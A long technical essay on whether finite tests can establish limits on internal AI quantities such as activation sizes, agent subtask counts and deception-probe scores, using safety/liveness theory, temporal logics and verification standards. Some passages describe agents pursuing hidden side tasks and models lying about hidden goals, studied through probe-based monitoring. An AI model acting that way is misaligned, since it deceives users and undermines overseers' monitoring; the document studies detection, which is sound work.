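# Can finite tests establish limits on unbounded internal quantities of AI systems?

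## What does it mean to test a limit on something inside an AI system?

People mostly check AI systems by running them on inputs and comparing the results with a specification, which is a statement of what the system must or must not do. Most specifications concern outputs, such as an answer, a piece of code, or a steering command, but some concern a number inside the system. A developer may require that no signal in a neural network ever exceed a certain size, or that an agent (a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools) never hold more than a set number of unfinished jobs at once. Such a rule applies to every input the system may receive and every step it may run, but tests cover only the inputs tried and the steps run. How much testing can establish depends partly on the form of the rule and partly on whether anyone can read the number.

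An internal quantity is a number that the system's internal state determines for a given input at a given step. We write q(x, t) for its value on input x at step t, where x is everything the system receives during a run, including replies from tools and any random draws.

### Three internal quantities

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every input. The weights of a finished model therefore form a long but finite list, which someone could in principle read to the end. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from those weights and a particular input, layer by layer, on the way to its output, and it computes them again for each new input.

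The size of an activation is the simplest internal quantity, and some activations are very large. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work, under which a model has "massive activations" if its largest activation exceeds 100 in magnitude and is at least 1,000 times the median. The maximum varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B, which has roughly five times as many weights.

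Theory gives no obvious upper limit either. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to a single coordinate of the vector that enters one particular layer. When that coordinate is large enough (in some models, low enough), the layer's output approaches a quadratic form, so doubling the coordinate roughly quadruples the output. A quadratic has no maximum of its own, so any limit on the activation must come from whatever limits the coordinate. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that earlier accounts of how these activations grow during training did not explain what stops the growth.

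A more familiar internal quantity is the length of an agent's list of open subtasks. *CP-Agent* (2025) traces the practice of keeping a list of pending, in-progress and completed tasks to BabyAGI, an early agent program. In Claude Code, a coding agent, each item starts as pending, moves to in progress and ends as completed or deleted. According to Anthropic's documentation, every change appears as a structured tool call that other software can log. The number of open items is the number pending plus the number in progress.

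The count has no natural maximum, because a task can split into parts, the parts can split again, and an agent can hand some of them to sub-agents that do the same. *LCM* (2026), which describes a way of managing an agent's memory, includes an "infinite-recursion guard" for this reason. A sub-agent that delegates work must state what it is keeping, and the system rejects the request if it is keeping nothing. But the guard does not count delegations, so a sub-agent can go on delegating if it keeps some of the work each time.

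The last example is a probe score. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity or a label from another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early probes for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods. These probes turn activations into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model is stating something it believes to be false. The best-known kind of probe, the linear probe, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Once someone picks a threshold, "the score never crosses it" is a limit on something inside the system.

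### Access

Whether a tester can see any of these numbers depends on their access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access black-box when auditors can only query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect its weights, activations, and gradients, which measure how the result would shift if a weight or activation changed slightly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also counts the source code and training procedure as part of white-box access, though typically not the training data. Measuring activation sizes and probe scores requires white-box access. Seeing the subtask list requires only a log of the agent's tool calls, but even that can be hard to get. In the LCM system, the parent agent receives a sub-agent's final answer but not its intermediate calls, so a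 tester who wants the full count has to collect every sub-agent's logs.

In AI auditing, "white-box" usually means that testers have access to the code, weights or activations. Software engineers sometimes use the term more strictly. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) says white-box testing requires a model of the system that testers can use to explore its behaviour, and he concludes that for now only black-box testing applies to neural networks. By that definition, even a tester with every weight is doing black-box testing, because the weights come without an explanation of what they do. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. The stricter definition is useful here because a tester may be able to read a number inside a system without knowing what values it can take.

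### Why put the limit inside?

A rule about outputs catches a fault after the system has produced it. That may be soon enough for a chatbot, since someone can still discard the answer, but an agent's outputs include actions such as sending an email or a payment, which nobody can take back. An agent with 400 open subtasks may have done nothing wrong yet, but a cap on open subtasks would flag the run well before the agent drops an important step or runs out of budget halfway through. Hollinsworth and colleagues show a similar case, using a probe on an agent with a legitimate main task and a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. In the episode they plot, the probe's score crossed its threshold at the first step of the side task, too late to prevent that step but early enough to stop the ones after it.

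Sometimes the output does not contain the relevant fact. The same researchers compared two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. The denial is true for one and a lie for the other, but the transcripts have the same structure once the models' reasoning is removed. No rule about the visible text can therefore permit one denial and forbid the other. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a system that asserts that the Earth is flat. An observer cannot tell whether it is lying or ignorant without finding out what it knows. He argues that establishing such properties requires either access to the internal processes or a justified inference about them.

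Proposals to limit the capability of AI have a similar motive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Waiting for a harmful output would defeat the purpose. Capability is a property of a whole system rather than of a single step in a single run, so it fits the definition of an internal quantity only loosely, but enforcing a limit on it raises the same problems.

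A weakness of internal limits is that crossing one may not harm anyone. An agent with 51 open subtasks, for example, may just have a big job. The measured quantity is a proxy for another concern, such as loss of control, and whoever sets the limit has to argue for that connection separately, because testing the limit can't establish it.

### Unbounded and unmeasured

A test of an internal limit can go wrong in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both leave the tester unsure.

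A quantity is unbounded if nobody knows in advance how large it can get over all the inputs and running times that the specification covers. An unbounded quantity need not ever become infinite, and the finite memory of a real machine does set some ceiling. A quantity is unmeasured if no available instrument can measure it directly, so people must infer it from a proxy.

An activation is measurable but unbounded. Anyone with white-box access can read its value directly, so the only doubt is about inputs that nobody has tried. The probe's score always falls between 0 and 1, but it is only a proxy for deception, which is what the tester cares about. This leaves doubt even about the cases already tested, because a run that scored 0.02 may have been deceptive. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification caught only 18.9% of the positive cases when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1%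 of neutral turns. The sum used to compute the score is also a proxy and has no built-in limits, so a tester who sets a limit on the sum instead faces both difficulties.

Each new run adds another true reading of the activation, but the meaning of the probe's readings stays in doubt, however many there are, unless somebody can establish independently whether the model was deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can currently do this for strategic deception with enough confidence to validate a detector. For example, a model that lies because a prompt tells it to play a liar may only be following instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by trying to detect knowing falsehoods, which are easier to label, and leaving out deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but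 true.

A quantity can also stop being measured without anyone intending it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now provides its list-keeping tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. The newer models presumably still have open subtasks in some sense, but there is no list to count unless a developer switches the tools back on.

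*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would become a minimum perplexity. Developers can compute perplexity precisely, but it does not measure capability directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the pretraining version of the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two models could therefore in principle have the same score and differ a good deal in what they can do.

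### Four kinds of specification

"Limit" can mean several things, and what a test can show depends on the meaning. In the table, q is the number of open subtasks on an agent's list, and M(x) is the peak value of q during the run on input x.

| Specification | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The list never holds more than 50 open subtasks | for all x and t: q(x, t) ≤ 50 |
| Boundedness | Some cap exists, whatever it may be | there is a number B such that for all x and t: q(x, t) ≤ B |
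| Limit on an average or a probability | The average peak is at most 20; or, at most one run in 1,000 goes above 50 | E[M(x)] ≤ 20; or P[M(x) > 50] ≤ 0.001 |
| Reaching a value | In every run, the list holds at least 3 open subtasks at some point | for every x there is a t: q(x, t) ≥ 3 |

A fixed cap of 50 implies boundedness, since B can be 50, but boundedness does not imply a cap of 50, because the true maximum might be 9,000. In the formula for boundedness, B comes before x, so one number has to serve for all inputs. Suppose an agent opens one subtask for every file in a software project. In each run, the list of subtasks peaks at the number of files, so no list grows forever. But if projects can be any size, no single B covers them all, and the agent fails the specification. The OpenAI proposal fits neither row as it stands. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should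 be, but they clearly want more than for some limit to exist. They describe a fixed cap without giving its number, so it cannot be tested until someone chooses one.

The limits on an average (E) and a probability (P) also require a statement of how inputs arise. A developer who draws inputs from last month's customers is testing a different specification from one who draws them from a collection of hostile prompts, even if the formulas look alike. These limits also allow exceptions, so if one run in 1,000 may go above 50, that run may go to 500.

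Reaching a value is the exception, because it requires something to happen, whereas a cap forbids something. In his 2026 paper, Sifakis similarly distinguishes invariant goals, which a system must respect continuously, from transient goals, which it can achieve and then set aside. Keeping resource use within limits is an invariant goal, and charging a battery to 80% is a transient one. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) uses the corresponding distinction between prohibitions and obligations.

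### Fifty subtasks, three thousand runs

Suppose an agent keeps a written list of open subtasks, and q is the length of the list. The specification requires that q never exceed 50, on any task, however long the agent runs. Testers carry out 3,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps each and record q after every step. This gives them at most three million readings, the largest of which is 31.

This is a finite test, meaning it inspects finitely many runs for finitely many steps each. In Sifakis's 2023 scheme, a test setup needs a generator, which supplies the inputs, and an oracle, which gives a verdict on each run. The oracle here only has to compare a whole number with 50, so nobody will dispute its verdicts, as they might if the specification concerned deception.

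Confirming a specification means showing from the evidence that it holds in every case it covers, and refuting it means showing that it fails in at least one. Both words are stricter here than in ordinary speech, where people say a result "confirms" a suspicion that it only makes more likely.

The testers have not refuted the cap, since they never saw a list of 51. Have they confirmed it? If not, have they at least confirmed that some cap exists, or that peaks above 50 are rare? The gap between 31 and 50 may only reflect which 3,000 tasks the testers chose. None of their runs went past step 1,000, but the specification covers every later step too. Would the same 3,000 runs be stronger evidence if the testers could also find a line in the agent's code that rejects a fifty-first entry?

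## Which limits can a finite record confirm, and which can it only refute?

The testers recorded only the beginning of each of their 3,000 runs, because they stopped watching every run by step 1,000. They can confirm or refute a specification from that record only if the verdict would stay correct however the runs continued and whatever the agent did on other tasks. For some specifications, the record can support only one of these verdicts, and for others it can support neither.

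### Safety and liveness

A property of a single run, which may go on forever, is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave this standard definition in 1985, and *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) restates it. "The list never holds more than 50 open subtasks" is a safety property because any violation happens at a particular step, and closing subtasks afterwards does not change the fact that the list held more than 50.

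A liveness property is one that a run can still satisfy after any finite beginning. "The list holds at least 3 open subtasks at some point" is a liveness property, since an agent whose list has been empty for 1,000 steps may still open three subtasks. No finite beginning can therefore refute it, but a beginning in which the list holds 3 open subtasks confirms it, whatever happens later. This makes it a co-safety property as well, meaning that every run that satisfies it has a finite beginning that confirms it.

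Boker and colleagues explain the definitions with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that tracks, step by step, which verdicts on a run are still possible. If the run violates a safety property, the monitor rules out the verdict "satisfied" at some step, but it never rules out that verdict for a liveness property.

Many specifications mix safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose a developer requires that the list's length reach 3 at some point and never exceed 50. A run that reaches 51 refutes the whole requirement because it violates the safety part. A run that has stayed at 2 for a week doesn't refute it, since the list could still grow to 3.

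If a quantity varies continuously, the exact wording of a cap can affect whether a test can refute it. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* gives the example of an output that must stay strictly below the square root of 2, when the tester can see only finitely many decimal places. If the true value is exactly the square root of 2, the readings 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on never show a violation. A cap of "at most the square root of 2" can be refuted, because a reading of any larger value will exceed the cap once it includes enough decimal places. Computers store activations with finitely many digits, so either wording works for them.

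### Prohibitions and obligations

Safety and liveness describe single runs, but a specification for an agent covers all of its runs. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Mohammad Torabi Dashti and David Basin treat a system as a collection of behaviours and ask whether it still meets a requirement when it loses or gains behaviours. A prohibition is a requirement that a system cannot break by losing behaviours. For example, a database that must never commit a malformed transaction still complies if someone removes the commit function. An obligation is a requirement that a system cannot break by gaining behaviours. A database that must let users commit transactions still complies after it gains an option to review them.

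The requirement that no run exceed 50 is a prohibition, and the requirement that some run reach 50 is an obligation. Some requirements are neither, such as the requirement that a system give exactly one output for every input. Removing a behaviour may leave some input without an output, and adding one may give some input two.

Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that black-box tests can refute only prohibitions and confirm only obligations. Both proofs rest on the fact that anything a tester observes in a system could also have come from a system with additional behaviours, so a sample can show that certain behaviours exist but not that there are no others.

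Any requirement that tests can refute must be a prohibition, meaning that removing behaviours from a system never breaks it. Suppose tests can refute a requirement R, so that any system that breaks R can produce some observation that no system satisfying R could produce. Take a system S that satisfies R, and remove some of its behaviours. If the smaller system broke R, it could produce such an observation. S could then produce the same observation, because it has all the smaller system's behaviours, but this contradicts the assumption that S satisfies R. The smaller system must therefore satisfy R as well.

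If tests can confirm R, then R is an obligation, meaning that a system that satisfies R still satisfies it after gaining behaviours. Suppose S satisfies R. Because tests can confirm R, S can produce some observation that only systems satisfying R could produce. Any system with all the behaviours of S and more could also produce that observation, so it satisfies R too.

A shorter argument proves the negative half of both results. A hypothetical "chaos" system that has every possible behaviour could have produced any record, including the testers' 3,000 runs with a maximum of 31. This system breaks every prohibition that any system can break, so no record can confirm such a prohibition. It also meets every obligation that any system can meet, so no record can refute such an obligation.

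Although nobody believes that their agent is the chaos system, the record does not rule it out. Testers who do rule it out must be relying on something else, such as an assumption about how the agent works or a proof from its code. Merely having the code is not enough. Torabi Dashti and Basin point out that the same limits apply to testers who use source code only to choose better inputs, because they still end up with a sample of behaviours. The limits also apply to testers who can read the agent's list at every step.

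### Dijkstra's remark

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, because most programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all. Torabi Dashti and Basin sharpen the remark by replacing bugs with behaviours. Tests can show that a behaviour is present but never that it is absent, even if the tester could run infinitely many tests.

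If a bug is something the system does but should not do, this is a stronger form of Dijkstra's remark. But a bug can also be something the system should be able to do and cannot. In that case, tests can show that the bug is absent but not that it is present. Suppose a magic 8-ball, a fortune-telling toy, must be able to answer "ask again later". A single such answer meets the requirement permanently. If the toy has not given that answer after a million shakes, the tester still cannot be certain that it never will.

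The words "even if the tester could run infinitely many" are needed because a system may be non-deterministic, meaning that it can do different things with the same input. An agent that picks its words partly at random may handle a task the same way a thousand times and differently the next time, so trying every task would not reveal all its possible behaviours. An imaginary tester who knew that the system was deterministic and completed one run for every input would see all its behaviours and could confirm a cap.

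Real testers would gain much less from this knowledge. If there are infinitely many inputs, or runs that never end, a finite test still leaves out some inputs or part of a run, so Dijkstra's original reason applies. In the notation q(x, t), the input x includes every random draw and every reply from a tool, so q has only one value for each x and t. The difficulty remains, but it now lies in covering the values of x, because testers usually choose the task and leave the rest of x to chance.

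Determinism also explains why everyday testing seems to break the rule about obligations. If a program should return a client's phone number and returns the wrong one, the tester reports a failure, although the program might get it right on another try. In Torabi Dashti and Basin's comparison, a coin that produces no coffee shows that a coffee machine is faulty, because people expect it to do the same thing every time, but a losing spin does not show that a slot machine can never pay out. Black-box tests cannot confirm determinism, however, because it is itself a prohibition.

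### No finite record settles boundedness

Finite tests can refute only prohibitions, and not all of them. For example, boundedness is the requirement that some cap exists. It is a prohibition because if no run of an agent exceeds a cap B, removing some of the runs leaves an agent that still never exceeds B. But no finite record can refute or confirm boundedness.

For the proof, take any finite record whose largest reading is 31, and imagine two agents that would both have produced it.

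- The first agent does exactly what the record shows. When the record of a run stops, this agent opens no more subtasks, and on all other inputs its list never goes above 31. It satisfies boundedness, with B = 31.
- The second agent also does exactly what the record shows. But in one run that the testers stopped watching at step 1,000, with 31 subtasks open, it opens a new subtask at every later step and closes none. At step t its list holds 31 + (t − 1,000) subtasks. Whatever B anyone proposes from 31 upwards, the list holds B + 1 subtasks at step B + 970, so no cap exists.

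The record fits both the first agent, which has a cap, and the second, which has none, so it neither refutes nor confirms boundedness. This is true however large the readings are. If the largest were nine million, the record would still fit an agent with a cap of nine million. The proof also works if every run ends. The second agent could open one subtask per file on projects that nobody has tried, which also rules out a cap if projects can be any size.

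Torabi Dashti and Basin give an example of the same kind, a requirement that a system output zero for at most finitely many inputs. A tester cannot refute it with any finite number of observed zeros, because that would require observing infinitely many outputs at once.

A single recorded value above 50 refutes the specification "never above 50". If a developer weakens this to boundedness, the claim that there is some limit, more agents satisfy the specification, but no finite test can refute it.

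### Pi-1, Sigma-1 and the table

Logicians call a statement Pi-1 if it has the form "for all n, P(n)", where n ranges over the whole numbers and a finite computation can check each case. They call it Sigma-1 if it begins with "there exists an n" instead. Several "for all"s in a row count as one. For q(x, t), this lets us treat "for all inputs x and all steps t" as a single "for all", as long as each input can be written as a finite string, because one whole number can then encode both x and t.

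A fixed cap is Pi-1 because it has the form "for all x and t", and a tester can check each case by running the agent on x for t steps and looking at the list. "Some run reaches 50" is Sigma-1 because it has the form "there exist x and t". Boundedness is Sigma-2 because it has the form "there exists a B such that for all x and t", which has two alternating blocks of quantifiers and begins with "there exists". "Every run reaches 3 at some point" is Pi-2 because it has the form "for all x there exists a t".

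A single case can refute a Pi-1 statement or confirm a Sigma-1 statement, but it generally can't do either for a statement with two alternating quantifier blocks. To refute boundedness, for example, a tester would have to find, for every bound B, a reading that exceeds it.

| Specification | Form | Refutable | Confirmable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap: q never exceeds 50 | for all (Pi-1) | Yes, by one reading above 50 | No |
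| q reaches 50 at least once, in some run | there exists (Sigma-1) | No | Yes, by one reading of 50 or more |
| q reaches 3 at some point in every run | for all, there exists (Pi-2) | No | No |
| Boundedness: some cap exists | there exists, for all (Sigma-2) | No | No |
| The long-run average of q is at most 20 | Pi-2 or Pi-3, depending on how one defines the average | No | No |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. A tester can confirm that one run reaches 3 by watching a finite beginning of it. The tester would have to try every input to confirm that every run reaches 3, and would have to watch some run forever to refute it.

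A tester can search systematically for a violation of a fixed cap by running the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. This interleaving, called dovetailing, eventually reaches every step of every input. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that it is certain to find a violation if there is one, provided the tester can produce all of the system's behaviours this way. If there is no violation, the search never ends, and the tester can't tell at any stage whether a later step will exceed the cap.

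Verification researchers have a parallel ranking called the safety-progress hierarchy, which Boker and colleagues extend from yes-or-no properties to numerical ones. Safety and co-safety properties make up its first level. Boundedness of a single run belongs on the second, because it means that the quantity is never above 1, or never above 2, or never above 3, and so on. Each alternative is a safety property, but the property that at least one of them holds is not.

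Limits on a probability are harder to refute, because chance affects which inputs the testers see. Suppose 10 out of 3,000 runs go above 50. Unless the testers know how probable each of the inputs in those runs was, this does not strictly refute the claim that at most one run in 1,000 does so, since they may have been unlucky. Torabi Dashti and Basin leave such claims out of their theory, noting that tests cannot refute a rule that slot machines must pay out 95%, except with some margin of error.

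### Limits on numbers

Yes-or-no verdicts leave out some of what the testers know. The testers cannot say whether their agent's list has a maximum possible length, but they know that any maximum is at least 31. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) develops a theory of such partial knowledge for properties that assign a number to each infinite run. Its ghost monitor tracks the values that the number could still take. A property is safe if finitely many steps are always enough to refute a false claim of the form "the value is at least v". It is co-safe if the same is true of false claims of the form "the value is at most v".

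The main example is a server that receives requests and grants them while a clock ticks. The minimal response time is safe because once the server has granted a request after 4 ticks, the minimum is at most 4 whatever happens later, which refutes "at least 5". The maximal response time is co-safe because a single wait of 9 ticks refutes "at most 8". The average response time is neither. Whatever has happened so far, the server might leave a new request waiting forever, which drives the average to infinity, or clear its backlog and grant every later request immediately, which drives it to 0.

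The peak length of an agent's list works like the maximal response time, because the largest reading so far is a lower bound that can only rise. Boker and colleagues prove that, when all values lie on one scale, the numerical definitions match the yes-or-no ones at every threshold. The peak is therefore co-safe, because "never above v" is a safety property for each v. A finite record cannot refute boundedness, which amounts to the claim that the peak over all runs is finite. It would have to refute "at most v" for every v, but a largest reading of 31 refutes it only for v below 31.

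The long-run average of the list's length behaves like the average response time. Suppose the list averages 12 over the first 1,000 steps and then stays at 40. The overall average is 26 after 2,000 steps and 37.2 after 10,000, and it approaches 40. If the list stays at 5 instead, the average approaches 5. The first 1,000 steps count for less and less as the run continues, so a record of them can neither confirm nor refute a limit of 20 on the long-run average.

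### Monitoring with finite memory

A monitor is a program that watches one run as it happens and updates an estimate of some quantity. Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, study how much memory this takes. Two counters are enough for the maximal response time, one for the current wait and one for the longest wait so far. Their monitor for the average response time uses three counters and division, and its estimates can fall as well as rise. A monitor with a fixed number of states can count only up to some limit, so it underestimates any longer wait. Each additional state raises that limit by one.

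Even with more memory, a monitor cannot determine whether the current maximum is final. Henzinger and Saraç explain that, in the yes-or-no setting, a monitor can reach a final verdict on every run only if the property is both safe and co-safe. A fixed cap is not co-safe, because a monitor can never issue a final "satisfied" verdict on a run that stays within the cap.

Numerical properties allow approximation. Henzinger and colleagues call a property α-safe if, on every run, the highest value still possible eventually falls to within α of the true value, or arbitrarily close to that margin. A property is β-co-safe if the lowest value still possible rises to within β in the same way. They prove that if a property is both, then for any error δ greater than α + β, a finite-state monitor can keep its estimate within δ of the true value.

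Only finitely many beginnings of a run leave the possible values spread over a range of δ or more. If there were infinitely many, then by König's lemma there would be an endless run on which the spread never fell below δ, since only finitely many different observations can occur at each step. But on every run the spread shrinks towards α + β or less, which is smaller than δ. The monitor keeps track of which of these beginnings it is at, and freezes its estimate once the run is no longer at one of them.

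The theorem guarantees nothing for errors of α + β or below, although the paper describes the result as monitoring "arbitrarily precisely". The estimate can be as precise as anyone wants only if α and β can both be zero. The theorem also requires finitely many kinds of observation, and the value must be a limit of values computed from longer and longer beginnings of a run and must be a finite real number on every run. The maximal response time fails the last condition because it is infinite if the server never grants some request, and the peak of an agent's list fails it if the list can grow forever.

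These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the list is already capped at 50 items, a monitor with 51 states can track the peak so far exactly, even though the peak might still rise from 31 to 50 at any moment.

A discounted version of a safety property does meet the conditions, with α and β both zero. A run scores 1 if it never violates the property, and 1 − 1/2ⁿ if the first violation comes at step n. After ten steps without a violation, the score must lie between 1 − 1/1,024 and 1, so ten steps fix it to within 0.001. Boker and colleagues call a property "discounting" if, for any tolerance, some fixed number of steps is enough to determine its value to within that tolerance on every run. They prove that, on ordinary numerical scales, the discounting properties are exactly those that are both safe and co-safe.

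A tester with 1,000 steps per run can measure the discounted score so precisely only because discounting gives late violations almost no weight. An agent whose list first reaches 51 at step 1,001 loses less than one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of its score. The testers could therefore know the discounted score of all 3,000 runs almost perfectly and still know nothing about what happens after step 1,000, even though the cap of 50 applies equally to those later steps.

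## What can a specification language say about an unbounded quantity?

A program can check a specification only if it is written in a specification language, which has a fixed grammar and exact rules for when a formula is true. Most of these languages can express a fixed cap on a number. Boundedness, the weaker claim that some cap exists, is harder to express, and several widely used languages cannot express it.

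### Caps in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as an endless sequence of steps, at each of which certain basic statements are true or false. The operator G means "at every step from now on", and F means "at some step from now on". In LTL, the cap on the agent's list of open subtasks is

G (q ≤ 50)

LTL does no arithmetic. It treats "q ≤ 50" as a single basic statement, and other software has to work out whether the statement is true at each step.

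No LTL formula made from such thresholds can express boundedness. A formula has finite length, so it mentions a largest threshold, say 50. Suppose one agent's list can grow without limit, and a second agent behaves the same way except that its list has exactly 51 items whenever the first agent's list is longer than that. Every comparison of q with a number up to 50 gives the same result for both agents at every step. The formula is then true of both agents or of neither, although only the second has a bounded list.

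Signal temporal logic (STL) works with numerical signals and attaches time intervals to its operators. For a run of 1,000 steps, the cap becomes

G[0, 1000] (50 − q ≥ 0)

STL also gives each formula a numerical margin, usually called its robustness. A positive margin means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative one means that it violates it, and the size is the distance from the boundary (*Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, 2026). *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) defines the margin of an "always" formula as the smallest margin at any time in the interval, or more exactly the infimum. With a limit of 50, a run whose list peaks at 31 has a margin of 19, and a run that reaches 53 has a margin of −3. A margin of exactly 0 doesn't determine whether the run satisfies the formula, because a list that peaks at 50 satisfies "at most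 50" and violates "less than 50", yet has a margin of 0 for both.

Testers can search for violations by looking for inputs that shrink the margin. But a margin describes only the recorded part of a run. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) defines it for a signal that stops at time τ, using only moments before τ. A margin of 19 over 1,000 steps therefore gives no guarantee about step 1,001.

More expressive signal languages have variables. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) defines margins for one of them, with the example of a signal that must settle down. The margin in that example depends on the 8-unit stretch where the signal varies least, among those starting within 10 units of a given moment. In a language whose variables can also stand for values, a tester could write "some number B is at least as large as every value of q". But this formula would be true of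 every finite record, because a finite set of readings always has a largest one.

### A bound without a number

Engineers often write F when they mean "within some number of steps, though I don't yet know how many". *From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, shows that F in LTL does not guarantee such a bound. In one of its examples, a system can stay in its first state for any number of steps, or forever. If it leaves, it spends one step in a second state and then stays in a third state forever. Suppose a light is on in the first and third states and off in the second. In every run, the light eventually stays on for good, but no single number of steps is enough for all runs, because the dark step can come after any number of steps in the first state.

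The logic PROMPT-LTL therefore adds an operator, F_p, meaning "promptly at some step". A system satisfies a PROMPT-LTL formula if there is a single number k such that, in every run, each event required by F_p happens within k steps. The user does not have to specify k.

PROMPT-LTL puts a bound on waiting times, not on values such as the length of a list, and the argument with the two agents applies to it as well. But a developer can sometimes turn a length into a waiting time. Suppose an agent starts with an empty list and opens at most 4 subtasks per step. The formula

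G F_p (q = 0)

requires that, from any point in any run, the list be empty within k steps. The list can then never stay non-empty for more than k steps in a row, so q never exceeds 4k. The formula is sufficient for boundedness but not necessary. An agent that always has exactly one open subtask violates it, although its list is as bounded as a list can be.

We can check such a formula without guessing k. Kupferman and colleagues divide each run into alternating green and red blocks and require every prompt event to happen within two blocks. If no block is longer than k steps, no wait is longer than 2k. LTL can require the colours to keep changing, which makes every block finite, but it cannot require one maximum length for all blocks. When the task is to build a controller with n states, no block can be longer than n + 1 steps. A longer block would repeat a state, and the controller could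 then loop forever without changing colour, which would violate the requirement that colours keep changing. No wait is therefore longer than 2n + 2 steps.

A bound may also depend on things outside the system. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out that nobody can in general guarantee promptness if a scheduler can delay a process without limit, so it assumes a limit on such delays. A bound for an agent that waits for people or slow tools would need a similar assumption.

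### Comparing runs

Within a single run, F_p adds nothing to F, because any event that happens does so after a finite number of steps. The two differ only when the same k must work for all runs. Boundedness also requires one number for all runs, so it is a hyperproperty, a property of a whole set of runs.

The simplest hyperproperties are the k-safety properties, where k is now a number of runs. A tester can refute one by showing finite parts of k runs that together break it. An ordinary cap is 1-safety, because one run is enough to refute it. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank's credit model. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is 1-safety. The rule that the model must not accept a rejected applicant after their income drops is 2-safety, because neither decision looks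 wrong on its own.

A specification in the language NOMOS has three parts. "Requires" statements set conditions on the inputs, a block of Python code runs the model, and "ensures" statements compare the outputs. One specification adds between 1 and 10 felonies to a criminal's record and requires that the model's estimate of the risk of reoffending not fall. Another tests a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program plays ten games from one starting position and ten from an easier one, using the same random seeds, and must land successfully at least as often from the easier start. This is a 20-safety property because it compares the results of 20 runs.

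NOMOS turns each specification into a program that generates related inputs and looks for violations. Christakis and colleagues checked 52 combinations of a property and a model and found violations in 33. A neural network trained on the criminal records violated 7 of its 12 properties.

Comparing runs is useful when nobody knows the right limit. A developer who cannot say how many subtasks a software project should need may still expect that deleting a file will not raise the peak number of subtasks on the agent's list. A NOMOS specification can contain arbitrary Python code, so it could record these peaks from the agent's log. But a comparison of peaks can be conclusively refuted only if the runs end. If the list has reached 40 subtasks for the smaller project and 35 for the larger one, the larger project's list might still grow past 40.

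Boundedness is not k-safety for any k, since no finite record refutes it, however many runs the record contains.

### Languages for neural networks

The VNN-LIB standard lets people send the same question about a neural network to different verification programs, called solvers. Version 1.0 covered only inputs and outputs. Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, can also refer to hidden layers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define its grammar and its exact meaning. A user declares a name, such as Z, for the values at some point inside the network, and can then write

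(assert (> Z[0,7] 100.0))

Given a VNN-LIB query, a solver looks for an input that makes all the query's assertions true. To check a cap of 100 on an activation, a user therefore asserts that the activation exceeds 100. If the solver finds an input that satisfies the query, the cap fails. If it proves that no such input exists, the cap holds for every input the query allows. A query can also include two copies of the same network, which allows 2-safety comparisons of the network's behavior on two inputs.

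Assertions in VNN-LIB cannot contain "for all" or "there is", so a user checking whether an activation is bounded has to choose a specific cap. They could try 100, 200, 400 and so on until one holds, but if the activation is unbounded, none will. Many solvers also treat a network as a function on the real numbers, although computers round their results. Because the solvers' verdicts may then be wrong about the network as it actually runs, Roy and colleagues require users to explicitly permit real-number reasoning.

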